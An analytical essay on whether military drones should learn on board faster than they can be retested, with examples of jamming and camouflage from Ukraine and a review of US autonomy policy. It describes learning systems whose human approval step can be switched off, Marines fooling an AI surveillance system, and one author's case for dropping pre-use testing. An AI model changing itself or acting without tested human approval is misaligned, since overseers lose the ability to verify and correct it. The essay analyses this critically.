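# Should Weapons Be Allowed to Adapt Faster Than They Can Be Retrained? The Operational Arguments

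## What does it mean for a weapon to adapt in the field?

A weapon adapts in the field when its behaviour changes during a war in response to something new the enemy has done. Soldiers and engineers have long made such changes themselves by altering tactics or equipment. Machine learning, in which a program's behaviour comes from examples rather than hand-written rules, could let a weapon alter its own software while it is in use. Some officers, engineers and analysts want armed forces to allow this because, they argue, enemies change their countermeasures (such as jamming, decoys, camouflage or a new radio frequency) faster than developers can retrain and test the software to cope with them. Opponents reply that people can deliver updates quickly enough, and that any weapon that has changed its own software since its last test is untested in its new form.

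As an example, an imaginary drone carries two pieces of trained software. A recogniser picks out military vehicles in camera images, and a classifier sorts radio signals to help the drone keep its link to the operator through interference. One morning, the enemy's vehicles are under a type of netting that is not in any of the developers' photographs, and a new jammer is disrupting the link.

### Frozen models and distribution shift

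To build the recogniser, developers collect images and label each with the right answer, such as tank, howitzer or truck. They feed the images through a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. For an image x, the network with parameters θ outputs f(x; θ). Training is a search for the θ that minimises the average error between those outputs and the correct labels. The developers then test the network on images they had held back. If the results are good enough, they save the model and stop changing its weights. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the US Naval Air Warfare Center, describes keeping the weights fixed after training as the standard practice in machine learning.

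A frozen model still processes new images, but its parameters no longer change, so the same image produces the same answer in March and in September. *Production ML systems*, a lesson in Google's machine-learning course, describes the trade-off for civilian systems: training a model once is simpler than training it continuously, but the model can go out of date if patterns in the data change.

Developers build the signal classifier in much the same way, with stretches of radio signal in place of photographs. A common task is to identify which of several standard schemes a transmitter is using to encode data on a radio wave. *Deep Domain-Adversarial Adaptation for Automatic Modulation Classification under Channel Variability* (2025) simulates five such schemes under two kinds of fading, which is the variation in signal strength that occurs when a signal arrives by several paths at once. A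 classifier trained under one kind of fading may do worse under the other, even though the transmitter has not changed.

Engineers call this distribution shift, meaning that the joint probability of inputs and correct answers, P(x, y), is no longer the one from which the developers drew their training examples. Training reduced the error only where there were examples. The network may have come to rely on any cue that happened to separate the classes in the training photographs, such as the outline of a turret, which netting can cover. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) Capability* treats such shift as usual in defence work, where operational data may be sparse, degraded or deliberately adversarial.

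Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, measured the netting half of the example. Working mainly at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, they trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncovered military vehicles of 15 types. They measured its performance by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and depends on both naming the right type and drawing an accurate box around the vehicle. The detector scored 86.6 on uncovered vehicles, 60.4 on vehicles under netting and 54.1 on vehicles under foliage. Most of the photographs were close-ups from the ground in which the vehicle was still plainly visible, so the difficulty lay mainly in telling similar types apart. Confusing types would matter in a weapon, since the test included both the German Leopard 2 and the Russian T-90. A drone's view, from above and further off, would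 probably be a harder test.

Accuracy can also fall without any enemy action. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained three classifiers of aerial scenes on one public image collection and tested them on two others with matching categories. The largest drop in accuracy was from 98.2 to 84.4 percent, and the smallest was from 97.9 to 93.3. The size of the drop depends largely on how much the new data differ from the old. When Goodman and colleagues trained a small network on pictures of digits tilted by up to 10 degrees, it classified every digit correctly at 10 to 20 degrees but only 22 percent of them at 90 to 120. That was a toy problem with 80 training images, but it explains why a recogniser can work well after one change of camouflage and fail after the next.

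With jamming, an opponent chooses the shift. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) models the received signal as x = x_clean + δ + n, where n is ordinary channel noise and δ is a disturbance that an interferer with no access to the classifier's parameters adds to make it fail.

A frozen model returns an answer for every input, without warning of any of this. Separate software can check for a shift, with mixed success. Almansour and Tonguz found that statistical tests on batches of 16 to 64 images generally worked better as the batches grew, but larger batches take longer to collect. Checks on single images took about four milliseconds or less. In one comparison, however, when these checks were set to a 95 percent true-positive rate, their false-positive rate was 83 to 88 percent, so they would sound the alarm nearly all the time. An operator may well learn of the new netting only by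 seeing the drone fail to recognize a tank.

### A ladder of responses

Armed forces already have a routine for handling this kind of surprise in their electronic equipment. The US Department of the Air Force's manual, *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021), covers systems such as radar warning receivers and jammers. When an enemy signal changes, engineers at a reprogramming centre assess the effect and agree on a response with the affected command. They can do nothing, change tactics, reprogram the system's data or software, modify the hardware or buy new hardware. Machine learning adds further options. Six responses are worth separating for the drone, and they differ in who decides and what anyone tests beforehand.

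The quickest way to adapt is for the operator to change tactics, for example by approaching from another side, flying where terrain shields the link, or ignoring the recogniser and relying on the camera picture. The operator or a commander decides. The software doesn't change, so it needs no new test, although the tactic may be untried. Units often change tactics while a slower adaptation is under way. Under the Air Force routine, the reprogramming centre recommends interim tactics to units while it works on the lasting fix.

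A weapon can also pick from a stored library. Engineers load several options, perhaps alternative radio channels or separate recognisers for snow and desert, together with a rule for switching between them. The weapon chooses in flight, but people have set the options and can test each one, along with the switching rule, before launch. Goodman and colleagues built a similar system in the laboratory, with several small image classifiers trained on different data and a "manager" program that weighted their answers by measures of how much to trust each one on a given image. Because the library is fixed, it can't help against the new netting unless that netting is already in it, even though the switching looks like adaptation to an observer.

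People can also load new mission data, the files of enemy signals and responses that radars, jammers and warning receivers rely on. This changes the system's reference tables but not its program. Analysts add the new jammer's characteristics to the file, engineers test the file in the laboratory and, if necessary, in flight, and a commander then decides what to load. The Department of the Air Force aims to release a change within 24 hours of confirming the need for it in an emergency, and within 72 hours in urgent cases. To save time, emergency files go out before the centre has checked that they work with the equipment that loads and services the system in the field. New mission data may let the drone cope with the jammer, but they do little about the netting, because what the recogniser has learned about vehicles is spread through its parameters, and no analyst can look it up in a table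 and correct it.

To handle the netting, people have to retrain the model and release a new version. Stein and colleagues did the retraining in a laboratory. Photographs of camouflaged vehicles were scarce, so they used an image-editing model to add netting, foliage and other camouflage to the photographs they had, corrected the labels by eye and trained the detector again. Its score under netting rose from 60.4 to 74.8, recovering a little over half of the loss the netting had caused, and its score on uncovered vehicles held steady. Drawing black bars across the training photographs instead raised the netting score to 68.5, so much of the gain came from practice with half-hidden vehicles of any sort. On multi-spectral camouflage, which mainly alters a vehicle's surface texture, the retrained detector scored 70.9, down from the original's 75.4. Results varied enough between runs that the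 fall may be chance, but regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that worked before, are meant to catch this sort of side effect.

In a supervised update, people choose the data, retrain the model, test it and approve its release. Depot retraining is the slow form, in which a central facility or the manufacturer does the work on a fixed cycle.

A unit near the front can do the same work itself. A small team gathers images from that week's flights, retrains the recogniser and tests it on whatever examples it has set aside, and a local commander approves the result. The data are fresher than the depot's, but the test is likely to be less thorough, since a team with thirty pictures of the new netting cannot spare many for testing. This too is a supervised update, because people examine and accept the new version before it flies.

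The last response is on-board learning. The weapon changes its own model or decision rules during operations, with no person approving each change before it takes effect. It may adjust its parameters, or it may leave them unchanged and add to a stored memory of examples on which its answers depend. Our drone would pass over several netted vehicles, adjust its recogniser, and run the next image through the altered version. Nobody labels those images in flight, so the software has to generate its own labels and learn from them. Goodman and colleagues warn that the system may mislabel what comes in and may lose older skills as it acquires new ones. Any testing before use consists of automatic checks that engineers built in beforehand. How well such methods work is a matter for experiment, but they are easy to distinguish from a supervised update, in which a person must approve each new version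 before it is used. In the Navy team's design, new weights had to meet set performance standards before they could replace the old ones, and a human supervisor had to approve the replacement unless someone had turned that requirement off. The computation is the same with or without the approval requirement.

### Where the dispute begins

People argue about whether to permit on-board learning at all, whereas they argue about the other five responses mostly in terms of speed and thoroughness. A weapon that learns in the field may behave differently in combat than in its last test because its model has changed since then, which cannot happen with a frozen model.

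A frozen model can still fail unexpectedly when its inputs change. The TNO detector lost 26 points under netting, though none of its parameters had changed. Investigators can reproduce such a failure by running the same model on the images from the mission, and what they learn applies to every copy in service. With on-board learning, the model changes too. The version that picks out a target may be only ten minutes old, and two drones that started with the same model may carry different versions after a day over different roads. A test before take-off covers the starting model and, to some degree, the learning procedure, but it cannot cover every model the procedure might produce.

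The frozen model is still not safe. Against unfamiliar netting, it is predictable mainly in that it will repeat the same errors until somebody replaces it, and the case for on-board learning rests on this weakness. US policy has not settled the question. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) points out that DoDD 3000.09, the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, calls for review after model updates. The directive does not specify how large an update must be to require fresh validation, or how often to re-examine a model that keeps learning.

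### Adaptation is not autonomy

Public argument about such weapons usually concerns autonomy, which is a separate property from adaptation. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), observes that this test depends on the human's role in targeting. A weapon can therefore meet it whether or not its software learns.

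A weapon can therefore be autonomous without adapting. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the late 1980s, is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. It homes in on radar emissions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues class it among older autonomous weapons whose simple tracking functions make them predictable. A weapon can also adapt without being autonomous. For example, a pilot could fly a drone by remote control and make every decision to strike, while a recogniser that learns in flight draws boxes around suspected vehicles on the pilot's screen. That drone is not autonomous under the directive, but its pilot would be relying on a model that nobody had tested in its current state.

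A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The last known version dates from January 2023. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the directive as working in part by defining levels of autonomy. Ranking weapons by autonomy would put the Harpy well above the piloted drone with the learning recogniser, though only the drone changes after its last test.

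The two halves of the example also call for different remedies. Most uncrewed systems depend on a continuous link to an operator, and CSIS notes that when jamming cuts the link, most of them fall or drift off course. A drone that can finish its task alone avoids this problem even with a frozen model, but it will still misidentify the vehicles under the netting. A recogniser that adapted to the netting in flight might identify them correctly, but it wouldn't help a pilot whose screen had gone blank.

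## What do the advocates claim, and who are they?

Some officers and analysts who complain that weapons adapt too slowly want weapons to learn on their own, but many want people to update the weapons faster. The full argument for on-board learning has six premises, and these officers and analysts usually state only some of them.

1. Enemies change their countermeasures often. The Australian Army Research Centre gives the example of an anti-drone jammer whose operators cannot alter its frequency band in the field. Once the enemy's drones move to another frequency, the jammer is useless. The test of this premise is how fast countermeasures change in war.

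2. Tested updates arrive later than the changes. Every fix comes after the change it answers, so the premise has to mean that the enemy has often changed again by then: the update delay is longer than the countermeasure interval. To judge it, one has to know why a tested update takes so long and how fast supervised updates can become. Armies can shorten a delay that comes from paperwork without letting any weapon learn.

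3. The resulting loss of performance decides engagements. A recogniser that becomes less accurate under netting does not necessarily cost anyone a battle, since an operator watching the picture might still recognise the tank. This premise depends on how much a shorter delay is worth.

4. On-board learning closes the gap. The software must change in the right direction as well as quickly, using data that nobody has labelled and that the enemy may have arranged. The matter to settle is what on-board learning can do that an update cannot.

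5. Its errors cost less than the delay. A weapon that has learned something false may attack friendly troops or civilians, while a weapon with an out-of-date model may miss its targets or be lost. Weighing the two takes evidence both on how on-board learning fails and on the value of a shorter delay.

6. Rivals will use it anyway. This raises the question of whether cautious states lose to less cautious ones.

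Premises 1 to 3 support wanting faster fixes, but not preferring a self-changing weapon to a few engineers with laptops near the front. That preference depends on premises 4 and 5. Premise 6 adds urgency only if those two are true, because if weapons that learn alone mostly learn badly, a rival that fields them has made a mistake that others need not copy.

The first five premises also have to be true of the same piece of software. Suppose an enemy changes radio frequencies every week and camouflage every season, and on-board learning works well on radio signals but poorly on images. The argument might then succeed for a drone's signal classifier and fail for its target recogniser. Evidence about fast-changing jammers does not show that a weapon's target recogniser should be free to change itself.

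### Three conclusions

People who start from these premises arrive at three different conclusions. The weakest is that updates should come faster, through quicker testing, better data links or simpler purchasing. The middle one is that units should retrain models near the front, within limits approved in advance. The strongest is that weapons should change themselves without a test before use. Only the strongest requires on-board learning, since supervised updates would satisfy the other two.

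Official language can leave it unclear which of the three is meant. On 30 November 2026, the two officials setting up a planned US Autonomous Warfare Command sent senior Pentagon leaders a memo describing its approved mission. The command is due to reach its first working capability by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command is to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in quantity to "operationalize adaptation". Vincent's report contains no definition of the phrase. The surrounding words are about production, industry and cost, which suggests the weak conclusion, but the phrase could equally describe a weapon that retrains itself.

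### Faster updates

In the United States, the weak conclusion is already policy. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in effect since 8 September, covers the modernisation of the department's software and promotes reusing existing code so that new capabilities arrive sooner. (Department of War is a secondary name that the Defense Department adopted in 2025.)

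Several writers want testing to improve and speed up as software changes faster. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" to test software that needs continuous updating. *The DoDs Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* cites the US Navy's 2024 update of Aegis, its shipboard combat system, on ships at sea. It argues that if forces can gain or lose an advantage through a download, they need to be able to test updates quickly and with confidence. An article in War on the Rocks (2025) recommends new ways of testing and points to the virtual tests that carmakers already use, but concedes that few defence projects have shown such methods to work as real operational tests in changing battle conditions.

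In *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (2026), an article for the US Army War College, the defence analyst Branko Ruzic argues that the United States has an "adaptation gap" whose causes are institutional rather than technological. Western procurement favours certification, reliability and oversight, while Russia puts weapons into combat early and uses the results to improve them. China, so far as Ruzic can infer from public signs, uses state direction and a strong civilian industry to pursue both quality and speed. Ruzic treats Ukraine separately, as a wartime system that a country at peace could borrow from but not reproduce.

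The main example is the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition that costs $30,000 to $35,000. Open-source trackers recorded about 2,800 Lancet strikes up to mid-2024, and Russia claimed a hit rate of 77.7 percent. When operators report a weakness, such as short range or vulnerable communications, engineers at the manufacturer, ZALA, respond within weeks. The upgrades Ruzic lists are better antennas, more powerful warheads and improved video transmission. People designed and built these changes, so the Lancet is evidence for keeping engineers close to users, but it provides very little evidence about whether a weapon should rewrite its own software.

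Ruzic's figures for the gap measure different things. The Western figure, five to ten years, is the time from concept to deployment of a new system, while the figure for adversaries, six to 18 months, is the time to adapt. It would be better to compare Russian changes to the Lancet with Western changes to a weapon already in service, and that difference may be smaller. Ruzic mentions that German contractors now send software updates directly to the theatre of war based on combat feedback.

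Ruzic does accept more technical risk than Western procurement usually allows. The article's five reforms are:

- standing agreements to try out prototypes with allies who are at war;
- cost per battlefield effect as a main measure of a weapon's worth;
- permanent fast purchasing routes, with development cycles of at most 12 months;
- a reserve of 1 to 2 percent of major programme budgets for research on problems found in combat;
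- contracts that pay for results rather than for meeting a specification.

Ethical review boards would decide within 72 hours instead of six months, and humans would still oversee autonomous systems. None of the five requires a weapon that learns on board.

### Retraining near the front

Lieutenant Colonel Joseph West and three co-authors defend the middle conclusion in their article for the Australian Army Research Centre. They note that mission command, the doctrine that leaves subordinates free to decide how to carry out a commander's intent, lets a junior leader change tactics on the spot but not modify the unit's software or hardware. They want to extend that freedom to robotic systems, with conditions. They define a tactically adaptable system as one that people can modify between engagements, and they call adaptation during contact with the enemy "unrealistic with current technology".

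They propose a deployable team of AI technicians, robotics engineers and software specialists that can produce, check and load an update within 24 to 72 hours. Headquarters would decide in advance which types of model the team may use, what inputs those models may take and how far mission settings may change. Within those limits, the team could act without full recertification, but it would still test each update on a local test rig or a simulated copy of the system before loading it on the real one. The authors cite Australia's Joint Electronic Warfare Operational Support Unit, which already works in a similar way and routinely sends new mission data to deployed aircraft.

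They offer three cases. In a US exercise, Marines got past an AI surveillance system by somersaulting, hiding under cardboard boxes and walking in single file, none of which the system had learned to recognise as human. The authors say retraining would have stopped the Marines from repeating the trick on later days, which is plausible, but they report no such retraining. In a NATO exercise, jamming cut the radio links to robotic vehicles, and technicians fitted other communications modules overnight, a hardware fix that involved no learning.

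The third case, from Ukraine, is the closest to the argument about camouflage. In mid-2022, according to the article, Russian forces adopted new camouflage and decoys that confused the recognition software on Ukrainian reconnaissance drones. Working with soldiers, volunteer technicians elsewhere retrained the model on new images, and a patch reached the drones within days. The article names no unit and gives no accuracy figures before or after the patch, so the case is better as an illustration than as a measurement. If it happened as described, it supports premise 1 and counts against premise 2, because an improvised group of soldiers and volunteers delivered a useful fix without on-board learning.

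The authors also treat the Ukrainian case as a warning. When units arrange their own changes, they may skip quality checks, and drones from neighbouring units may end up running different software and working badly together. The authors therefore want a formal team with defined authority. On-board learning would make these incompatibilities harder to manage.

### No test before use

Captain Jason Nunes, a US Army signal officer, clearly defends the strong conclusion in *DOD Policy Ignores Machine Learning*, which he wrote in a private capacity while studying for a master's degree. The article appeared in *Signal*, the magazine of AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and electronics. It is undated but must be later than November 2012, when the Pentagon first issued DoDD 3000.09. The year probably matters little to the argument, because the 2023 version of the directive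 closely follows the first, according to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*.

Nunes argues that machine learning improves software faster than programmers can, by making many small changes in response to new information. In Nunes's view, the directive cancels this advantage by requiring extensive testing after every change. Nunes adds that China is adopting machine learning aggressively and that a split second can decide a fight, and concludes that the Pentagon should remove the test requirement. Nunes expects this to improve weapons' performance, lower testing costs, free programmers for other work and create a technical lead that deters rivals.

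The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) confirms that the directive requires new tests after changes due to machine learning. But Nunes overstates the directive's reach by naming cyber defence systems among those affected, since it excludes cyberspace capabilities. The rule also still allows machine learning in weapons, because developers can test and field a frozen model.

A larger difficulty is that the article conflates two kinds of speed. One is the time improved software takes to reach the weapon, which dropping the test would certainly shorten. The other is the time the weapon takes to react in a fight, which is what Nunes's split second refers to. A frozen model can react as fast as one that is still learning. Fewer tests would speed up a weapon's reactions only if the untested changes happened to make it quicker, and without a test nobody would know beforehand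 whether they had.

Nunes's article lacks much of the argument set out in the six premises. It does not discuss jamming, camouflage or any other countermeasure, and gives no example of a weapon that failed because a tested update came late. It assumes premise 4, that learned changes are improvements, and relies on competition with China, which is close to premise 6. The proposal is also broader than the strong conclusion requires. Removing the test requirement altogether would also exempt changes that programmers make by hand, and enemies outpacing retraining is no reason to leave those untested.

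Of the writers discussed here, only Nunes defends the strong conclusion, but that is little evidence of how many officers and engineers agree with him. Technical work can also leave the option open without recommending it. For example, the US Navy researchers built a learning system whose human approval step could be turned off.

### Must a human order every strike?

Nunes answers two worries about safety. The first is that machines will become too clever to control. Nunes replies that machine learning in weapons is narrow and serves specific functions. Even if that is so, narrow target-recognition software can still mistake a Leopard 2 for a T-90. The second worry is that weapons will behave unexpectedly. Nunes replies that the United States "has a human-in-the-loop requirement for kinetic military action", where "kinetic" means using physical force. If a person must order every strike,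 an unexpected change in the software should do limited harm.

US policy contains no such general requirement. According to the Congressional Research Service, the directive asks that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what is appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation. People must make broad decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but they need not control each engagement by hand. Policy does not prohibit weapons that select and engage targets on their own. Senior officials must approve most of these before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive that review when there is an urgent military need.

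Militaries have long used weapons that can engage targets without a person firing each shot. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, notes in a 2026 paper that the Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot defence systems can all do this under defined conditions. The group asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for time-critical defences. This request implies that current law does not require a human order for every strike.

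Nunes may mean something looser, since the article also says that a human must instruct these systems to carry out their mission. That requirement is closer to actual policy but offers much less protection. A commander who sends out a drone relies on what tests have shown about its behaviour. If the drone then changes its recogniser on the way, the commander has approved only the earlier version.

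Even if the United States adopted the stricter rule, the person giving the order would often depend on the same software that had changed. An operator who sees a box labelled "tank" on a blurred image, with a few seconds to decide, may accept the label. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that short decision times and people's tendency to trust automated advice can turn supervision into a rubber stamp. Operators would still catch some errors, especially obvious ones, but their approval could not replace a test of how often the altered recogniser is wrong.

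The order would also be hardest to give where on-board learning is most useful. While the link works, a drone can send its pictures back and people can retrain the model. When jamming cuts the link, no update can reach the drone, and no operator can approve its strikes. The same group calls lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy, but notes that the human fail-safe is then absent. If the Pentagon had also dropped the test requirement, nobody would have checked what the drone had learned before it attacked.

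## How fast do countermeasures change in war?

In Ukraine, soldiers have changed radio settings and tactics within weeks, while new antennas, cables and guidance equipment have usually taken months. Premise 1 therefore holds fairly well for radio links, but there is much less public evidence about camouflage. Most of the intervals officers and analysts quote are estimates rather than figures calculated from dated changes.

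People who write about the war often confuse two lengths of time. The countermeasure interval is the time between one enemy change that affects a weapon and the next, and the update delay is the time from an enemy change to a working fix. An army that needs six months to answer a new jammer has a long delay. If the enemy doesn't change the jammer for two years, the interval is also long, and the fix is useful for most of it.

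### Radio frequencies

A pilot flies a first-person-view (FPV) drone by watching live video from its camera. Most of these drones need one radio channel for the pilot's commands and another for the video, and a jammer drowns out one or the other. In 2023, the drones used only a few standard frequencies, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones*. Once jammers covered those, drone makers moved to other frequencies, and jammer makers followed them.

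Euromaidan Press' *Jamming no longer works* summarises a published account of the contest between Ukrainian jammers and Russian FPV drones by Senior Lieutenant Ihor Shutyi, who commands the electronic warfare company of a Ukrainian infantry brigade. In early 2024, jammers mounted on Ukrainian pickups were bringing down the drones with one standard module for frequencies around 900 MHz. By spring the drones were using anything from 750 to 1,050 MHz. Crews needed four or five modules to stop them by summer, and seven by autumn. That is six extra modules in roughly eight months, or about one every six weeks, although Shutyi dates them only by season and several may have become necessary at once.

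Ukraine responded with jamming hardware. Seven 50-watt modules drew more power than a pickup's generator could supply, so crews added battery packs, and infantry could barely carry the bigger kits. Better software would have helped these crews little, because a transmitter built for one band cannot jam a drone flying on another.

Russian forces may need only new software to move their drones to frequencies that Ukraine can't jam. In 2025, an officer with the call sign Istek, who heads electronic warfare in Ukraine's 13th Khartiia Brigade, told Ukrainska Pravda about a drone that hit the unit because nobody could jam it. The team examined the drone's radio chip and found that it could work from 300 to 1,100 MHz. Russian pilots were then using only part of that range, but new firmware (the software that runs a device's hardware) could move them anywhere within it. The brigade therefore orders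 jammers for frequencies that the Russians haven't used yet, although it can't get all it needs at once.

Some manufacturers have tried to build jammers that can change frequency as easily as drones do. Yaroslav Filimonov, head of the Ukrainian firm Kvertus, says in Electronics360's *Ukrainian startups are reinventing electronic warefare to suppress deadly drone attacks* (2025) that FPV drones can now use frequencies from 200 to 1,500 MHz. Since 2024 Kvertus has concentrated on amplifiers that can produce whatever frequency a detector picks up. Within the amplifier's range, operators can respond to a new drone frequency by changing settings, where they once had to buy another module.

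Ukraine's own drones went through a similar contest. *Speed and Risk* (Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler, 2026) describes how Russian jammers cut the control links of large numbers of Ukrainian FPV drones before 2024. In spring 2024, small teams of Ukrainian programmers brought two sets of custom firmware, MILELRS and MILBETA, into wide use. The firmware added encryption and channel switching, and it ran on the civilian components that soldiers already had. Russian forces then turned to jamming the video. Ukrainian firms responded with equipment that sends video at much higher frequencies and with drones that relay the signal, but video jamming was still a problem in 2026.

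How fast the Russians adapted in this case depends on whether one looks at the control link or the whole drone. The control-link firmware, with later revisions, was still in wide use two years after its introduction. The drone as a whole faced a serious new threat much sooner, because the Russians switched from jamming the control link, which the Ukrainians had fixed, to jamming the video. A signal classifier that had kept learning about control-link jamming would have been no better at handling video jamming.

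Tactical changes need no factory and can happen even faster, but their dates are seldom recorded. For *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, Laichter and Moroziuk (2026) visited a unit of the 112th Territorial Defense Brigade whose new jammer had surprised Russian drone crews. Maps of flight paths show the drones going around the position afterwards. The unit also noticed that some drones turn back to the last place where they had a signal, so it switched the jamming on and off to keep them circling until they ran out of fuel. "For a time" it could also send a false command that made drones disconnect and fall. That wording suggests that the Russians fixed the vulnerability, but the officer in charge gives no dates.

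### Where the quoted intervals come from

Estimates of how fast countermeasures change range from a week to six months. The shortest comes from Oleksandr Yakovenko, the founder of TAF Industries, which makes up to 100,000 FPV drones a month. Schwennesen and colleagues report him saying that Ukrainian firms work on a weekly cycle. He was replying to a German arms executive who had compared Ukraine's drone development to playing with Lego, so the figure is probably not a careful measurement.

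The eight-week figure comes from a 2023 electronic warfare conference covered in Breaking Defense's *‘They’re also learning’* (2023). Air Commodore Blythe Crawford, commandant of the Royal Air Force's Air and Space Warfare Centre, said there that a developer who releases version 1.1 has eight weeks before version 1.2 is due. Captain Iaroslav Kalinin, a Ukrainian reserve officer and technology entrepreneur, told the same conference that the drones in a slide presentation would be obsolete within two months. He is probably the Yaroslav Kalinin whom Ukrainska Pravda names as director of Infozakhyst, which makes drone-detection equipment.

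In *Mass Precision Strike*, a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, Bronk and Watling (2024) say that a drone force needs updates to software, behavioural logic, sensors and radios every six to 12 weeks. They inspected Russian and Iranian drones, watched drones in combat and interviewed manufacturers and operators, so they had much more evidence than a conference speaker usually does. But they couldn't attribute much of their data because of secrecy, and an outsider can't tell which changes they counted or how many were to software.

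Oleksandr Barabash, technology chief of Falcons, a Ukrainian firm that sells radio-detection systems, told Electronics360 that the most advanced equipment becomes obsolete in less than six months. Schwennesen and colleagues put the average length of Ukraine's innovation cycle at six months. Their endnote cites a March 2025 conversation with the general director of a company that makes unmanned boats and underwater craft. The figure is one manufacturer's estimate, and it comes from a different branch of the industry than the FPV drones that most of the article covers.

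UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* reports a more recent estimate from Maria Berlinska, who heads the Ukrainian project Victory Drones, that technology at the front can change within several months. Berlinska was speaking at a September 2026 forum that a defence industry association helped to organise. Berlinska also wants engineers to forecast Russian developments six months to a year ahead. If they can, some changes that reach the front suddenly are visible long beforehand to people who know where to look, as with Istek's chip.

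Many of these speakers sell drones or the means of stopping them. Their firms benefit from a short cycle because customers have to replace last year's purchases. The speakers may still be right, because manufacturers hear early when something has stopped working. Crawford, Bronk and Watling have less commercial interest, and their estimates are close to the roughly six weeks that Shutyi's account implies.

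The speakers are also counting different things, which is a harder problem. A weekly change might be a corrected fault or a better antenna mount, while a six-month cycle might produce a new model of drone. Developers need to retrain a recogniser or signal classifier only when the enemy affects its inputs, and none of these speakers estimates how often that happens. Six to 12 weeks is a reasonable working figure for radio equipment on the most contested parts of the front, but it is probably too short for changes that require retraining.

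### Satellite-guided weapons

The most detailed public figures on a countermeasure's effect are for GPS-guided weapons. In May 2024 The Washington Post reported on confidential Ukrainian assessments of how Russian jamming had affected these weapons, including the JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary aircraft bomb into a guided one.

Ukraine introduced JDAMs in February 2023, to the Russians' surprise. Within weeks jamming had reduced the hit rate, and bombs were missing by 20 metres to 1.2 kilometres. The United States and the manufacturers delivered guidance systems more resistant to jamming in May. Russian forces stepped up their countermeasures over the summer, and the hit rate fell to its lowest point in July. The fix therefore took two to three months to arrive, and the Russians had seriously weakened it about two months later. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* discusses leaked US documents that also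 suggested jamming was affecting the bombs.

This is the clearest case in the public record of an enemy changing about as fast as the fixes arrived. Still, the bombs hit their targets more than 60 percent of the time for much of the year, and Ukraine kept using them. The Post calls the May fix a patch but doesn't say whether it was new software, new parts or both. The pattern of early success and quick decline fits Watling and Reynolds's observation in *Meatgrinder* that Russian forces in 2023 got better at handling problems they already faced but struggled to anticipate new ones.

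Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell, did worse. According to the same assessments, more than half of the shells hit their targets at the start of 2023, but the rate fell below 10 percent over the next several months. The assessors warned that the true rate is uncertain because crews fired far fewer shells later in the period and observers did not see many of them land. Jamming may not fully explain the decline. Guided shells from other countries also became less effective, including some that do not use GPS, and the Ukrainians did not know why. Ukrainian gunners stopped using Excalibur in 2023, before anyone had fixed it, and the United States stopped sending it.

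By the second year of the war, jamming could make guided rockets fired from HIMARS, a truck-mounted launcher, miss by 15 metres or more, a serious error when the target is a pontoon bridge. Ukrainian units began attacking known jammers with drones before firing, which worked in some cases. Ukraine's military command also asked its allies for older, unguided rockets, which cannot be jammed.

The slowest response in this group took most of a year. In May 2024, Reuters' *Ukraine's long-range glide bomb blunted by Russian jamming* reported on the Ground-Launched Small Diameter Bomb, an aircraft bomb that Boeing had adapted for ground launch. Ten months later, the United States was preparing to resume deliveries after firing 19 upgraded bombs in tests. The upgrade included reinforcing the weapon's internal connections, according to Ukrinform's *U.S. to resume shipments of long-range bombs to Ukraine*.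 The air-dropped version had meanwhile hit its target nearly 90 percent of the time, by the Ukrainian assessment, so jamming was only part of the problem.

Russia has had to protect its own satellite navigation from jamming. *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov expected Russian long-range drones to carry 20-element anti-jam antennas that same month. Such an antenna can combine its elements' signals to suppress whatever arrives from the direction of a jammer, and more elements let it cope with more jammers. *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming* (Livingstone, 2026) cites intelligence officials and experts who said by November that jamming could still stop the upgraded Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia fires at Ukrainian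 cities, but that the new hardware meant Ukraine needed roughly twice as many jammers for each one.

These cases show that an enemy can make a guided weapon ineffective within months. They are weak evidence about retraining, because the weapons were losing a navigation signal and had no trained recogniser to update. Anyone who cites Excalibur to support on-board learning still has to explain what the shell could have learned.

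### Fibre-optic cable

A drone can also do without radio. A fibre-optic drone trails a thin glass fibre from a spool, which carries the pilot's commands and the video as light, so jamming has no effect.

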